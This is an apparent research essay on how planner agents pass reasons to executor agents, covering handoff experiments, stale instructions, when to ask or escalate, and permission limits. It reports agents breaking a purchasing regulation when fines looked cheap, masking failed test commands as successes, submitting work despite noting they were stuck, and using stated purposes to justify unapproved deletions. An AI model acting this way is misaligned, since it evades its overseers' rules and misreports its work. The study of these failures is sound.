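Even if I-PASS caused the whole improvement in 2014, we can't attribute it to the contingency plans or the synthesis. The hospitals introduced the five-part format together with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, regular observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign with posters. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't tell which measures were essential. Doctors may have made fewer mistakes because they understood the reasons for treatment better, because they forgot fewer facts, or because they took more care when a senior colleague was listening.

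A trial could separate the effects of contingency plans and the synthesis by assigning wards to versions of the format with one, the other, both or neither. If one part accounted for half of the reduction seen in 2014, it would lower preventable adverse events from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions. The trial would need roughly 27,000 admissions for an 80% chance of detecting this, and more to allow for similarities between patients on the same ward.

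A simulated night shift would be a cheaper way to test whether knowing the reasons helps doctors handle unforeseen obstacles. Every doctor would receive the same action list, and the laboratory would reject the same blood sample, but only half the handovers would explain why the patient needed the test that night.

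## Writing reasons into plans for language-model agents

A language model can read a reason written in an ordinary sentence, so a planner can pass one on by adding a line to the executor's prompt. Three companies that build agents have published advice on what such a prompt should contain. OpenAI says a plan should include everything its executor needs to know, Cognition at first recommended sharing the whole history of the work, and Anthropic recommends a detailed brief for each subagent.

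### Plans for a reader with no memory

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* contains a template for plans, called *ExecPlans*, for long jobs by its coding agent, Codex. The planner has to write for a complete beginner who has only the plan and the current files and remembers no earlier plan.

An ExecPlan begins by explaining why the work matters to a user, including what they will be able to do that they could not do before and how to see it working. Under the template, the planner must repeat every assumption it relies on. It must also resolve any ambiguity in the plan and explain each choice. The planner should avoid describing a feature so narrowly that the code compiles but does nothing meaningful.

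The executor adds to the plan as it works. A Decision Log lists each decision with its rationale, date and author. The "Surprises & Discoveries" section lists unexpected bugs and similar findings, with short evidence such as test output. If the executor changes its approach, it has to record why, so that another agent could restart the work from the plan alone.

The log has no separate field for rejected alternatives, although a rationale can mention them. Software architects have long used a format that includes them, and *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) calls such decision records the rarest and most valuable documents for agents in research software. OpenAI's template doesn't instruct the planner to list which changes the executor may make. It instructs the executor to resolve ambiguities itself and not to ask the user for next steps, so an executor that meets an obstacle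 has a lot of freedom but may not know which changes it is allowed to make.

OpenAI reports that a very similar template let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. It does not compare this result with results from plans that leave out the reasons.

### Sharing the whole history

Yan (2025), of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that a written brief is not enough. He imagines an agent that divides the work of building a clone of the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One is asked to make a moving background with green pipes and produces something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird.

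Copying the original request into both briefs would specify which game the subagents should imitate. But in a real system, the request may come out of a long conversation, and the planner may have looked things up before dividing the work. Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces, which include all messages and actions.

Even then, the bird and the background could have clashing styles, because each subagent chooses a style without seeing the other's choice. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and these decisions can conflict. A planner can't write down the reasons for them in advance, because the subagents make the decisions. Yan's simplest solution is to have a single agent do all the work in sequence.

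Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that some multi-agent setups now worked, as long as only one agent changed the code. He still recommended sharing as much context as possible, but Cognition's reviewing agent worked best with none of the coding agent's context. It found an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposed, about 58% of them severe. Without the instructions, it could question choices the coding agent had accepted, such as an insecure design requested by the user. The coding agent then used its fuller context to decide which findings mattered.

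So withholding reasons may help an agent that checks work, even if it hurts one that has to repair a plan. Cognition gives no figures for a reviewer with shared context, so outsiders can't judge the size of the benefit. Yan also found that managing agents tended to give overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when the manager had limited information about the code. They also tended to treat their subagents, wrongly, as having the same information they did.

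### What a subagent's brief must contain

In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans a research project and gives parts of it to subagents that search in parallel. At first, the lead agent could write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

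Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The reason for the task isn't on the list, although an objective may imply it. If the user had wanted to know whether to order chips this year, and the brief had included that reason, the first subagent might have treated 2021 as background. The other two would still have duplicated each other's work, because a subagent can know why the user needs an answer without knowing which other subagents are looking for it.

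Some subagents need very little explanation of why they are doing a task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends a separate agent for well-defined lookups, such as reading a customer's full order history and returning only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs. If the lookup fails, the subagent may still need to know the reason for it, for example to decide whether last year's order would do.

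### A database migration in three versions

Suppose an online shop is changing its database before it introduces a new login page. One step adds a unique index on customers' email addresses, which speeds up searches and also makes the database refuse two accounts with the same address. The planner could write the step in any of these ways:

- *Bare instruction.* Add a unique index on the email column of the customers table.
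- *With its purpose.* Add a unique index on the email column of the customers table, so that the new login page, which searches open accounts, never finds two for one address.
- *With fuller reasons.* The same instruction and purpose, followed by:
  - Assumption: no two accounts share an address, because the clean-up in March removed the duplicates. Check again before starting.
  - Constraint: keep every account. Deleting one also deletes its orders, which the tax records need.
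  - Rejected alternative: merging accounts that share an address. Couples sometimes share one and would see each other's orders.
  - Permitted changes: you may change the index. Ask before changing any customer's data.

The database cannot build the index because 212 addresses each appear on two accounts, one closed and one open. The executor can think of five repairs but cannot tell from the instruction alone which to choose.

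| Possible repair | With the purpose | With the fuller reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Build an ordinary index, which allows duplicates | Fails, because two open accounts could later share an address | Fails for the same reason |
| Delete the closed accounts | Works | Breaks the constraint |
| Merge each pair of accounts | Works | Repeats a rejected alternative |
| Erase the address from the closed accounts | Works | Needs permission |
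| Limit the index to open accounts | Works | Works and is allowed |

Knowing the purpose lets an executor rule out the repair that would not work, but not the three that would do damage. An executor with the fuller version can choose the last repair even though the planner never mentioned it. It also learns that the planner's assumption was false, and it should report this in case other steps rely on that assumption. If it had repeated the check as instructed, it would have found the duplicates before starting.

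Even without being told, a capable model might avoid deleting customer accounts. It is less likely to think of couples who share an address, so including the rejected alternative in the plan may be more useful than including the constraint. If some pairs were two open accounts, no permitted change would work, and the executor would have to ask.

Even the longest version doesn't say that the shop must stay open, perhaps because the planner thought it too obvious to mention. But on some databases, building an index the ordinary way stops the shop from taking orders until the build finishes.

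### What experiments have varied

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 change what one agent passes to another. They measure the benefits and drawbacks of larger changes in context, but none isolates the effect of reasons the way the train-booking test would.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at set points and had another agent finish the job. The second agent always received the original task and the edited files. In some runs it also received the full record of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed fields such as changed files, test evidence and uncertainty.

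Across three successor models, each of the three additions cut the median number of actions and results by 20–59% and the number of tokens read by 42–63%. The full record made the first prompt much longer (a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note), but the successor needed so few turns that it read less overall.

Success improved less. When the model Qwen took over from itself, it solved 46.4% of tasks with the files alone and 50.8% with the structured note, a difference that chance could explain. The gains were larger when the first agent had just edited the code after a failed test. They reached up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for another successor, Devstral. At that point, the files alone do not show what failed or why the agent changed them. Reasons may therefore matter more after a failure, but the records also contained the test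 results, which alone could explain the gain.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheap model and a strong one partway through coding tasks. The edited files stayed in place, and the second model received the full record of the first model's work, a summary written by the first model, or no record. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Switch | Full record | Summary | No record |
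|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (cheap) to Opus 4.7 (strong) | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheap) to Sol (strong) | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 |

A strong planner with a cheap executor resembles the last two rows. Removing the record in those rows lowered success by about five points. It also raised the cost of the Claude pair from $0.51 to $0.59 per task, so leaving out context to save money had the opposite effect. When the cheap model went first, the strong model did better without its record, perhaps because the record contained mistaken ideas that the strong model would not have had by itself. Passing the full record to Opus cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start. Yan's advice to share full traces therefore seems to apply when the trace comes from the stronger model,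 but not when it comes from the cheaper one.

Two studies come closer to removing reasons. *AdaptAgent* (2026) describes a team of agents that adapts existing code to a new project. Removing a summary of what the adaptation was meant to achieve reduced performance on changes to the program's logic by 30.8–70.8% more than removing the plan or information about the surrounding code. But the summary also specifies what to build, so it does more than give a reason for steps the agent already has.

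*ReCAP* (2025) tested an agent that breaks a task into subtasks and returns to the larger plan after each one. Success fell significantly when the software restored only the names of the steps, without the reasoning behind them. The test used one long cooking task, and the same agent planned and acted. Its reasoning may also have included facts as well as reasons.

The wording of a reason can also matter. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents shared evidence to answer a question together. Accuracy fell by 35 to 51 points when the sender's own sentence replaced the original evidence, but by at most two when a paraphrase of the evidence did. In one case, the evidence was that a library's generator had two hours of fuel and that nobody could refuel it because of a petrol shortage. The sender wrote only that the generator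 lasted two hours, which was not enough for the day. An agent that read this might sensibly have suggested fetching more fuel.

Standing instruction files, which agents read at the start of every session, have produced weaker results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared ways of supplying these files over 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex and found no measurable effect on correctness. Any effect was probably smaller than 10 to 15 points. Most failures occurred because the agents could not design or connect the code properly, rather than because they lacked information about the project. However, the tasks did not include deliberate obstacles.

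### Whether reasons dilute attention

Important lines are easy to miss in a long plan. Yan explains the success of Cognition's reviewer by arguing that models make worse decisions as their context grows, a problem he calls context rot. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), average reward on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks rose from 0.627 to 0.718 when software deleted all of an agent's earlier reasoning from its history. Deleting only the passages that a scoring method selected raised it to 0.738.

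Salle and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4, which scored lower without its earlier reasoning. In any case, an agent's running thoughts differ from a planner's reasons because they include false starts and comments on finished steps. Deleting them may therefore help even if a few selected reasons would have been useful.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for agents, recommends brief instructions that state the goal first and do not prescribe the steps. OpenAI instead demands exhaustive plans, but both put the purpose at the beginning. A planner short on space could therefore cut detail from the steps before cutting the purpose.

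The number of tokens added depends on how many steps have notes. The fuller reasons for the email index add about 100 words, or perhaps 130 tokens. If an executor rereads them on each of 50 turns, they add 6,500 tokens, which is less than 3% of what the executor read per task in Jiang and colleagues' run on financial documents. Notes of the same length on 40 steps would add 260,000 tokens and more than double the total. Caching would make the repeated text cheaper but not less distracting. Full notes therefore make sense only for steps where an obvious repair could do serious harm, such as those that delete data, send messages or spend money.

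### Reasons that go out of date

A reason can become outdated between the time the planner writes it and the time the executor reads it. Most of the evidence concerns outdated instructions rather than reasons, but it gives some idea of how agents handle outdated text.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied a project whose instruction file still gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the command in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents had combined it with another command that made the result look like a success. They almost always fixed the bug anyway, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra actions. No agent corrected the instruction file, so later agents would have had the same problem.

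An outdated reason is harder to detect than an outdated folder name because it doesn't produce an error message. If the tax rules changed and the shop no longer needed its old orders, the executor could obey the constraint for years without noticing.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested a similar case. Agents inherited six short notes from earlier work and could look up the source records of two before making a business decision. According to one note, a discount had driven customers away and must not be used again, but a newer record had withdrawn this finding. Agents looked up that note's source in only about one in five episodes, and in the main run 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated note.

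When the software used one of the two lookups to retrieve the relevant record, 145 of 150 decisions followed the newer finding. The agents could evidently use the correction but rarely looked for it. When Nakayashiki removed the bad result and the prohibition from the note, the agents looked up its source about two-thirds of the time, so a firmly stated constraint seems to have discouraged checking. Showing the date of the latest record had no clear effect. In a further experiment, telling agents to prioritize checking notes that limit an option they were considering improved decisions by 89.3 points. An instruction to check again, like the one in the migration example, may therefore work better than a date alone.

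Agents may also follow an outdated instruction even when they notice that it conflicts with the code. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Xu and Wu then added a sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation, and to report the disagreement. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

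In these projects the file was always the outdated source. If a team had just decided to replace its old conventions, the same sentence would make agents copy the old code. A stated reason would let agents tell the two cases apart. An agent can check "Use print, as the other modules do" against the code and drop it if the modules have changed. "Use logging in new code, because we are replacing print" explains why the existing code still uses print. Xu and Wu did not test whether agents would use such reasons.

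Some developers try to detect when text is outdated or keep the text close to the code. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a program that warns an agent when source files have changed but their documentation has not. *Lore* (2026) proposes storing the reasons for a change in the message that programmers save with it, so a later agent can tell which version of the code a reason was about. Neither method would detect a change in the tax rules.

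### When the stated reason did not produce the step

A language model can write a convincing reason that had no influence on its choice. The planner might have added the unique index because similar projects in its training data had one, then cited the login page when it had to fill in the purpose. Such a reason can still be correct, like the after-the-fact justifications discussed earlier.

How an untrue note affects the executor depends on which part is untrue. The executor can check in the code whether the login page searches open accounts. If the planner claims to have looked at the data, the software's record of actions will show whether it did. The rejected alternative is harder to check. If the planner invented it to complete the form, the executor might avoid a good repair, or wrongly assume that the planner had considered all the other alternatives.

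Recent experiments suggest caution, though they cover only a few kinds of task. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents judged a failing source's results to be useless but kept querying it, and rarely stopped to answer even after five such judgments. The agents do not seem to have made these judgments up, since they matched ones the researchers obtained separately. A planner may likewise write down a true and sensible reason that has little to do with what it does next.

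An executor can have the same trouble with a reason it receives. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested three models on poker decisions and found that putting the decision rule in the prompt did not reliably make them follow it. One model had more difficulty applying the rule than knowing it. In the train-booking test, this would count as an unused reason.

False reasons can do more harm than missing ones. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that people who report software bugs often include a guess about the cause, and that agents are frequently misled when the guess is wrong. A planner should therefore mark its guesses as guesses. Developers can also test an important reason by changing the fact it cites and running the planner again. For example, if a planner says it added a unique index because the login page uses email addresses, but still adds one when the page no longer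 uses them, the login page was probably not the reason. Because a model's choices vary, the test requires several runs, so it is worth doing for a plan that agents will reuse but not for every step.

### Reasons as excuses

An executor that knows why a rule exists can also argue that the rule does not apply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the models were given only the rule, ten always or almost always complied, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of runs.

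Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, although five models stayed at 100%. The fine equaled the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it would save money on average unless a fine was certain. Whether a model complies depends on whether it treats the rule as binding or the fine as a price.

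The agents rarely concealed their violations. Of the explanations given for more than 6,000 violations across all experiments, 96% mentioned the regulation. A supervisor who reads the explanations could therefore find most of the violations, but an explanation that discusses the rule is no evidence that the agent obeyed it.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) advises the opposite, that rules for agents should include their reasons because reasons make compliance more consistent. It bases this on research into how people follow rules. The two positions may be compatible, because a penalty is a consequence of breaking a rule, while a purpose is what the rule protects. No experiment here compares the two kinds of reason for the same rule.

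An executor can also use a stated purpose to justify an action the planner didn't intend. In the migration example, it might work out that the tax office no longer needs orders from before 2010 and delete the accounts that contain only those. Even if it is right about the tax records, it could destroy data that the shop needs for warranty claims. The planner can reduce this risk by stating permissions separately from reasons, as the fuller version does by requiring the executor to ask before changing any customer's data. The executor can then cite the tax records to explain why it is asking, but it can't use them to justify deleting the accounts without asking.

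## When to improvise, when to ask and when to stop

In the migration example, the fullest version of the plan included an instruction for the executor to ask before changing any customer's data. Such an instruction makes sense if asking causes less trouble, on average, than it prevents. A small model shows when that is true and how much the answer changes when the plan includes reasons.

### The cost of each choice

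Suppose the executor has thought of a local repair for a blocked step. Let p be the chance that the repair breaks something the executor cannot see, and so fails one of the tests of a safe repair. Let L be the loss if it does, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. Assume for now that the planner's answer is always right. Improvising is then better than asking when

pL < c.

If a wrong improvisation would lose 200 minutes of somebody's time and asking would take 10, improvising is better only when the chance of getting it wrong is below 5%. If that chance is 20% without the reasons behind the plan, improvising loses 40 minutes on average, so the executor should ask. If knowing the reasons lowers the chance to 3%, the average loss falls to 6 minutes, which is less than asking would take.

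The executor can also stop and leave the step undone, at a cost s. The table uses s = 25.

| What the executor can do | Best choice without reasons | Best choice with reasons | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvise or ask | Ask (10) | Improvise (6) | 4 |
| Improvise or stop | Stop (25) | Improvise (6) | 19 |
| Only improvise | Improvise (40) | Improvise (6) | 34 |

As long as the executor can ask, having the reasons saves at most c, however large the possible loss. Written reasons are therefore most useful when communication is slow or unavailable. Cooksey's simulations are consistent with this: the robot that always called its planner did clearly worse once a call counted for more than about four actions.

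When the stakes are very high, knowing the reasons behind a step may not change the decision. If L is 5,000, the expected loss from improvising is 150 even at p = 0.03, so the executor should ask even if it knows the reasons.

Reasons can also show that a repair is dangerous. Suppose they always show whether a repair would do harm, and that 20% of repairs would. The executor asks in those cases and makes the repair in the others, for an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. But an executor that can neither ask nor stop gains nothing from learning that its repair is dangerous, unless the reasons also point to a better one.

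*Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for language-model agents, stated as a chance of being right that must exceed 1 − c/L, or 0.95 here. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) had already described a three-way choice. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that used an email to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was moderate, and went ahead if it was high.

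The model above has a similar middle zone if the planner sometimes answers that no repair is safe. The executor then has to stop even after asking, so asking costs c + ps. With the same figures, the executor should improvise when p is below about 6%, ask when p is between 6% and 60%, and stop without asking when p is higher.

### Misjudging the risk

The executor has to rely on its own estimate of p. DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate the case to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed in how much accuracy they required. Two were as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of about 54%, while four reached that point only at 91% or more. Two executors with the same plan and reasons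 could therefore make opposite choices.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. Confidence also fell too little as questions became harder, which matters because blocked steps are often the hard ones.

A plausible reason may raise an executor's confidence more than its accuracy. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated implausible answers to common-sense questions higher after reading a model's arguments for them. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), average confidence in wrong answers rose from a baseline of 3.46 to 3.90 with the fullest explanations. However, confidence also tracked accuracy better with those explanations. Neither study tested executors at blocked steps.

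Suppose a convincing but incomplete reason lowers the executor's estimate of p to 0.03 when the true figure is 0.15. The executor then improvises at an average cost of 30, when asking would have cost 10. The extra 20 is five times what an accurate reason saves. If more than one reason in six were misleading in this way, an executor that can ask would do better without any reasons.

Thinking longer may not help. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for a system that searched for evidence, and longer reasoning made the reasoning models more overconfident. An executor may likewise gain more from checking the fact behind a reason than from thinking further about the reason.

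The planner can be wrong too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can escalate to a senior agent, which is right with probability q. Adding q to the model makes the expected loss from asking c + (1 − q)L. If q is 0.95, this loss is 20, and the executor should improvise whenever p is below 10%. A poor description of the obstacle would presumably lower q.

### Branches written in advance

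Instead of explaining a step, a planner can write what to do if it fails. This works best for a few foreseeable failures that leave little time for thought, such as the low potassium result in the hospital example. The executor needs no judgment, and people can test these instructions beforehand.

The number of branches in a plan can grow exponentially. Ten conditions that can each hold or fail produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and Ginsberg objected to this kind of growth in universal plans. Branches also don't cover failures that the planner did not foresee.

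Suppose the branches cover a share f of failures and are always right. The executor has no reasons to work from in the remaining failures, so the average loss over all failures is 10(1 − f) if it can ask and 40(1 − f) if it can only improvise. With reasons instead of branches, the average loss is 6 in either case. Branches are therefore better than reasons if they cover more than 40% of failures when the executor can ask, or more than 85% when it can't.

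### Agents that ask too little

If the executor can ask questions, the planner doesn't have to guess in advance which reasons will matter. But the executor has to notice that it is missing something. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested this with 300 database and software tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). They left three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, and gave agents a tool for asking questions. A model behind the tool answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

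| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The fall is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve them all only about 13% of the time. The rates for individual gaps were also low. Claude resolved just 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and no model resolved more than 37% in the software tasks. Noticing a problem did not always prevent failure. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

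Asking every question before starting would not solve this. When Claude could read a database task but not explore the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps. Like unforeseen obstacles, most of the gaps became apparent only during the work.

Training may help models ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. However, they tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

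Other research finds that agents ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten models consistently asked for too little clarification, and another in which agents tended to invent missing tool inputs. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites evidence that agents often act even after naming a risk.

A planner could also tell the executor how bad a wrong action is compared with asking. DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating. This ratio alone barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate of right choices rose from 62.0% to 63.9%, but adding extended thinking raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 87.1% with both the ratio and more reasoning. However, the prompts also included an accuracy figure for each case, which an executor at an unforeseen obstacle would not have.

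### Agents that ask too late

The best time to ask depends on which information is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at different points during the work. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% of the work | Supplied after 90% |
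|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool-use tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| An input, such as the data source (tool-use tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| A constraint (software repairs) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Halfway through the task, supplying the goal raised success only to 0.44. The goal therefore belongs in the plan from the start, but the executor can ask about a data source later. Gulati and colleagues claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than no clarification, but their results for constraints in software repairs contradict this. Some of the averages also come from very few tasks.

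When agents could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through the work and Claude did so at 50%, both too late for most questions about the goal.

In everyday use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) and less often to get approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

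### What questions cost the person who answers

A person who oversees several agents can answer only one question at a time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search existing records, ask, or continue with unaffected parts of the task. Let r be the chance that the records contain the answer, and a the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

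ra(1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − a)ᵏ).

With r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, this falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. An executor searching old messages for a planner's reasons should therefore stop at some point and ask. If it has other work, asking early may be better, because the person can answer while it continues. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' policy cost 18–31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. They assumed that answers were always correct.

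Agents can also ask fewer questions by estimating how much an answer would improve the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on simulated cooking tasks. It satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when the user could easily correct a wrong answer, which means a lower L in the model above. Ordinary reasoning agents generally asked less as their reasoning effort increased, whether or not a question would have helped.

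Answering questions can also give people false confidence. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), users who answer clarifying questions can feel better understood and become more willing to accept a flawed answer. A planner who has just answered questions might likewise check the repair less carefully.

### One agent for both roles

An agent that both plans and acts may still have the reasons for a step when that step is blocked. This arrangement suits tasks short enough for the agent to keep its whole history, especially when each decision depends on earlier ones, as in Yan's game example.

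The agent then has to be good at both roles, which can be expensive. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics test, using Claude for both added $1.17 per task and hardly changed the score. If obstacles came up in one task in 20, the extra cost would be worthwhile only if using a single agent saved more than about $23 per obstacle.

On long tasks, the agent may also lose its reasons through context compaction.

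### Limits that hold whatever the reason

The shop in the migration example could give the executor a login that can change indexes but not customer records. The executor then could not delete an account, however persuasive its argument about tax law. In the model, such limits reduce L. If they cut the worst loss from 200 to 50, the expected loss from improvising at p = 0.20 is 10, the same as from asking, even if the plan gives no reasons.

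*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings for each session, including ceilings on irreversible effects, computing costs and the number of times agents can delegate a task further. The surrounding software enforces them, and agents cannot negotiate. Permissions also narrow at each handoff. If Sᵢ is what agent i may do and Rᵢ is what its role allows, then

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Rᵢ.

A subagent therefore never gains a permission that the agent above it lacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that each handoff should preserve the chain of authority, so that people can trace who authorised an action.

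Credentials can enforce this narrowing cryptographically, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that choosing the permissions may still depend on a model. If a planning model gives the executor access to all customer records when it needs only the index, the credential will enforce a limit that is too broad.

Limits can be more flexible than a yes or no. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that apply only under stated conditions, such as within a particular region. The shop could similarly let the executor erase email addresses from closed accounts but not open ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and permissions that adapt to the risk where the stakes are high. It also suggests separate limits on what an agent may delegate, because an agent that can do a task well may not be able to judge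 which other agents can.

Limits on what an executor may do can block good repairs as well as bad ones, and a permitted repair can still be wrong. The executor's permissions would allow an ordinary index, for example, but that would defeat the purpose of the step.

### Rules against discretion

People who favour strict rules value predictability. Other agents can plan around an executor that always asks, and developers can test whether it does. Let d be the average loss to others from not knowing what the executor will do. The total loss from improvising with reasons is then 6 + d, so a rule of always asking is better when d exceeds 4. Discretion also lets an executor justify getting around a restriction, as some of Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing agents did when they learned how small the fine was.

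People who favour discretion reply that rule-writers, like planners, cannot foresee every obstacle. Swissair's smoke checklist, for example, assumed the crew would have plenty of time. A rule to always ask also fails when nobody can answer, or when too many executors ask at once, as Waymo's cars did. If thousands of executors run the same model, a bad rule can repeat across all of them just as a bad judgment can.

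Much of this disagreement depends on how well executors judge p. While models remain as overconfident as these studies suggest, the case for rules is strongest where a mistake cannot be undone. A rule to ask before every irreversible action might not require many questions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appear to be irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000. But Claude classified each action separately, which could miss harm that builds up over several actions that each look reversible.
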